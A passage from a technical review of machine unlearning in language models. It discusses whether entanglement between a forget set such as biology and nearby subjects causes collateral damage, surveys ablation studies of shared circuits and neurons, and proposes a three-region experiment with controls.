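where the columns of V are a concept's directions, K is how many it has, and the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets. For one direction each, this is just the squared cosine, or 0.41 for the two vectors with a cosine of 0.64. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space, but also if one concept's space lies entirely inside a larger one. In the second case, the larger concept still has directions of its own, so an overlap of 1 doesn't mean that removing the smaller concept would erase both.

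### Changing the network and keeping the data

Wybitul and colleagues varied the network and kept the forget set the same. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. They used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which confines updates from biology articles to a small region of the network, for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The ordinary steps came first. If the two kinds of step had been mixed throughout training, even a low share of SGTM steps would have separated biology considerably, because the region would have absorbed unlabelled biology from the start.

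Afterwards, they left the region in place and applied the same unlearning methods to each model as if it were an ordinary trained network, using no information about how it had been trained.

First, they checked that the models really did differ in entanglement. For samples of text from each set of subjects, they averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the resulting sets of vectors in three ways. One was the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues. Another was the maximum mean discrepancy,

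$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where x and x′ come from one set, y and y′ come from the other, and k is large when two vectors are close together. This can detect differences that averages miss. In the example with one set at 0 and the other at −1 and 1, a standard choice of k gives 0.35, whereas two identical sets would give 0. The third measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both sets onto 512 random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and averages the squared differences between them.

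By all three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps increased. The largest change was between 40% and 60%, which divided the models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. Biology moved away from the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science) about two thirds as much as from the retain set.

As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the separation between the adjacent subjects and the retain set. SGTM treats these two the same way, so their separation should have stayed constant. It increased, though only a quarter to a third as much as the separation between biology and the retain set, which SGTM was meant to change. The researchers suspect that the region absorbed biology from medical and chemistry articles.

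They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters as far as possible from their starting values. RMU scrambles the activations for biology texts. The table compares the most entangled model with the least entangled ones after each method had raised the biology loss by 0.4.

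| Method | Rise in retain loss, most entangled relative to least | Rise in adjacent loss |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The result for WGA is the most convincing. The fully ordinary model had the largest increase in retain loss at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as before. The adjacent subjects followed the same pattern even though none of the methods trained on them. For RMU, the increases in retain loss were about a hundred times smaller than for WDR, so the fourfold difference is between two very small increases. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well under RMU as the less entangled group. WDR may benefit less from the separation because it never trains on biology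 texts.

This is stronger evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage than a comparison of forget sets in one network, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. For example, it concentrates biology in a small set of parameters, and unlearning might do less harm when it has to change fewer parameters, even if the activations overlap as much as before.

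The models may also have had different biology losses before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained entirely with SGTM was already poor at biology before they deleted its region. Wybitul and colleagues used the same architecture and region size, so their less entangled models probably also started with a higher biology loss than the more entangled ones. The same rise of 0.4 could then mean different amounts of forgetting in each model. Comparing models with equal biology losses before unlearning would test this.

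The experiment also used only one trained model for each share of SGTM steps. Repeating the unlearning with five random seeds shows how much the unlearning varies, but not how much retraining the models would change the result. A useful extra control would be to apply SGTM to a random 3.7% of articles, the same share as biology, and then unlearn biology. If that also reduced the damage, separating biology would not be the explanation.

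### Removing the overlap from trained networks

Several studies have located what two tasks share in a trained model and then removed it. The closest to a direct test is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which covers six tasks, including addition, logic and science exam questions, in five language models. For each task, Li and Subramani identified a circuit, meaning the parts of the model that contributed most to its answers. They then divided the circuits of each pair of tasks into a shared core and the parts found in only one, and removed these sets one at a time.

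Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. At first sight, this suggests that most tasks depend heavily on what they share. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

However, the circuits in this test consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons. Two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, the circuits hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of exam questions from the same benchmark. The shared core was nearly empty, so they couldn't run the test on these circuits.

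The search method also mattered. For a given task, only 23% of the parts selected by either of two circuit-finding methods were selected by both. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their parts. A region may therefore be shared according to one method but not another.

Experiments on multilingual models have found parts shared across languages that the models need to function. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed 1% of the parameters, chosen for their importance across English, Chinese and French. This raised one Qwen2.5 model's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Removing parameters important for a single language did much less general damage. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) turned off neurons that were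 active for a text in all ten languages they tested, which reduced performance by as much as 91.6%.

Such a collapse shows that the model needs the region, but not that the languages share knowledge in it. For example, a region that keeps activations at a reasonable size would be essential for every language without storing anything about any of them. The neurons that count as shared can also vary from text to text. In *Sharing Matters*, almost no neurons stayed in the same category across all the examples for a task.

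This dependence varies between models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports suppressing the 0.5% of neurons most important for a task. In three models, including Gemma 3 12B, this reduced accuracy only on that task. In four others, including Llama 3.1 8B, the damage was similarly selective only after the researchers spared the neurons important for all seven tasks.

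Removing neurons can damage performance in one subject while barely affecting distant ones. When Han and colleagues removed the top neurons for one language task, scores on other language tasks fell by 20.4%, while scores in other domains fell by less than 0.5%. This shows that language can be separated from other kinds of task, but not that two language tasks can be separated from each other.

All these studies chose parts of a model because they were active or important for at least one of the tasks or languages tested, so the harm from removing them is unsurprising. The studies show what an ordinary model happens to depend on, but not whether training could have produced a model that works without its shared region.

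### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have reserved a region for what two concepts share and then removed only that region. The closest designs always keep the shared part, which is the joint parameters in Shilov and colleagues' work and the core in Roland and colleagues' work.

A direct test could give a network three regions: P_A for virology, P_B for general biology and P_S for what they share. Texts about virology would update only P_A, texts about other biology only P_B, and texts on shared topics such as genetics only P_S. Ordinary texts would update the rest of the network. All three regions would usually be active for all biology texts, so the network could use the genetics in P_S when training on virology instead of learning it again.

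The experimenter would also switch off P_S for a fraction q of the virology and biology texts. If q is 0, the network is never trained to work without P_S. As q rises, the network has to learn other ways to predict those texts. Training several networks with different values of q would test whether training can make a shared region unnecessary, and how much this worsens performance.

After training, each of the three regions can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The experimenter would measure performance on virology, general biology and joint material for each combination. The joint questions should be new, so that the network can't answer them from memorised facts about particular organisms.

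The numbers in the next table are invented to show the pattern each explanation predicts. They assume that half the virology questions require facts about viruses and half require genetics, and that the general biology questions are divided the same way. Half the joint questions concern viruses and half concern other organisms. A score of 100 matches the intact network, and 0 means guessing. Each cell gives the scores on virology, general biology and joint material, in that order.

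| Regions removed | Shared region idle | Knowledge duplicated | Private parts suffice | True dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| P_S | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| P_A | 50, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 100 |
| P_B | 100, 50, 100 | 100, 50, 100 | 100, 50, 100 | 100, 50, 100 |
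| P_A and P_S | 50, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 50 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 50, 0 |
| P_B and P_S | 100, 50, 100 | 100, 0, 50 | 100, 0, 0 | 50, 0, 0 |
| P_A and P_B | 50, 50, 100 | 50, 50, 100 | 50, 50, 100 | 50, 50, 100 |
| All three | 50, 50, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If P_S is idle, removing it changes nothing, no matter which other regions are missing, because the genetics knowledge is in the rest of the network. If the knowledge is duplicated, P_A and P_B each hold a copy of the genetics for their own subject. Removing P_S alone then does no harm, but removing it together with P_A removes both copies of the genetics that the network can use for virology.

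If the private parts suffice, removing P_S leaves the same scores on virology and general biology as it does under duplication. P_A contains enough facts about viruses to answer the virology questions without any general knowledge of genetics. The only difference from duplication is that the score on the joint questions falls to 0 as soon as P_S is removed. Under true dependence, removing P_S immediately lowers the scores on both subjects.

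Removing only P_S and testing only virology and biology would therefore give the same result in the first three columns. Removing only P_A would be even less informative, since the scores would be the same under all four explanations.

One way to measure whether P_A can stand in for P_S is to compare the damage from removing both with the damage from removing each separately. If D_A is the number of points lost on virology, the interaction is

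$$I_A=D_A(P_A\cup P_S)-D_A(P_A)-D_A(P_S).$$

In the table, this is 100 − 50 − 0 = 50 if the knowledge is duplicated or the private parts suffice. It is 0 both if P_S is idle (50 − 50 − 0) and under true dependence (100 − 50 − 50), but removing P_S alone easily distinguishes these two cases. The calculation works poorly when scores are already close to guessing, because a further deletion can't lower them much.

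Real scores would fit these columns less neatly, because a network might duplicate some of its knowledge of genetics and depend on P_S for the rest. The eight combinations also can't distinguish an idle region from one whose contents are copied elsewhere in the network, because none of them removes the copy. Researchers could locate the copy by training a new mask after deleting P_S, and then remove it too.

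### Controls

Deleting any large region can do some harm, so each deletion needs a comparison with a random region of the same size. Li and Subramani match the number and type of parts and define

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% after a random deletion and 30% after the circuit is deleted, necessity is 0.5. A random set of individual weights can be matched more closely to the set being tested. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), a study of the parameters that language models use for coding, matches the random set on size, distribution across the weight matrices and weight magnitudes. Magnitude matters because zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one.

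A random region is still an imperfect comparison if the network uses every shared region more than the average region. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds another control. It studies neurons that help a model judge grammar in a second language, and compares the model's behaviour with and without a preceding prompt. Removing neurons active in both conditions did more harm than removing an equal number of grammar neurons active only with the prompt, or an equal number of unrelated neurons. In the three-region design, the corresponding control would remove an equal number of neurons from P_A or P_B.

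The experiment also needs networks that never had a shared region. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduces a mixture-of-experts model with an expert that processes every token, and reports that the other experts could not replace this shared expert when it was disabled. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that removing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than removing any other expert. But when they trained otherwise similar models without shared experts, the advantage of models with shared experts shrank or disappeared as more experts were active for each token.

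A network can depend on a shared region it was trained with, even if a network trained without one would do just as well. To test this for the three-region design, one could train a second network that has no P_S and lets joint material update both P_A and P_B. If it scored as well as the original network on all three tests, a shared region would be unnecessary in principle, even if the original network depended on one. Training another network without the joint material would show how much genetics it could learn from the virology and biology texts alone.

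Each version should be trained several times from different random starting values, because one network might duplicate its genetics while another with the same settings depends on P_S. Averaging their results could produce a pattern that neither network has, so the individual results matter as well as the average. If an experiment locates the shared region after training, that search should also be repeated. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* reports that repeating its search with three seeds changed the selected region by at most 7.3 percentage points on average.

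Brief fine-tuning on ordinary text that contains no genetics can show whether a drop in performance was only a temporary disruption. If the scores recover only after fine-tuning on biology, researchers can compare the speed of recovery with how quickly the network trained without joint material learns from the same fine-tuning. A much faster recovery would suggest that some of the genetics was still there.

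If the network still answers questions on both subjects correctly after P_S is removed, it may have kept their common content, or the questions may have been too easy. Questions about inheritance in an invented organism, for example, would be hard to answer from memorised facts. A developer who wants to keep both subjects would want scores on such questions to stay high, while someone trying to delete the common content would want them to fall and remain low after relearning.

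The whole procedure should first be tested on networks where the answer is known. Boglioni and colleagues did this for unlearning by controlling which weights learned facts about invented people. Here, one network could learn invented facts that both subjects need, storing them only in P_S. A second network could also store separate copies of those facts in P_A and P_B. The ablations should detect dependence in the first network and duplication in the second. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust their results on genetics.
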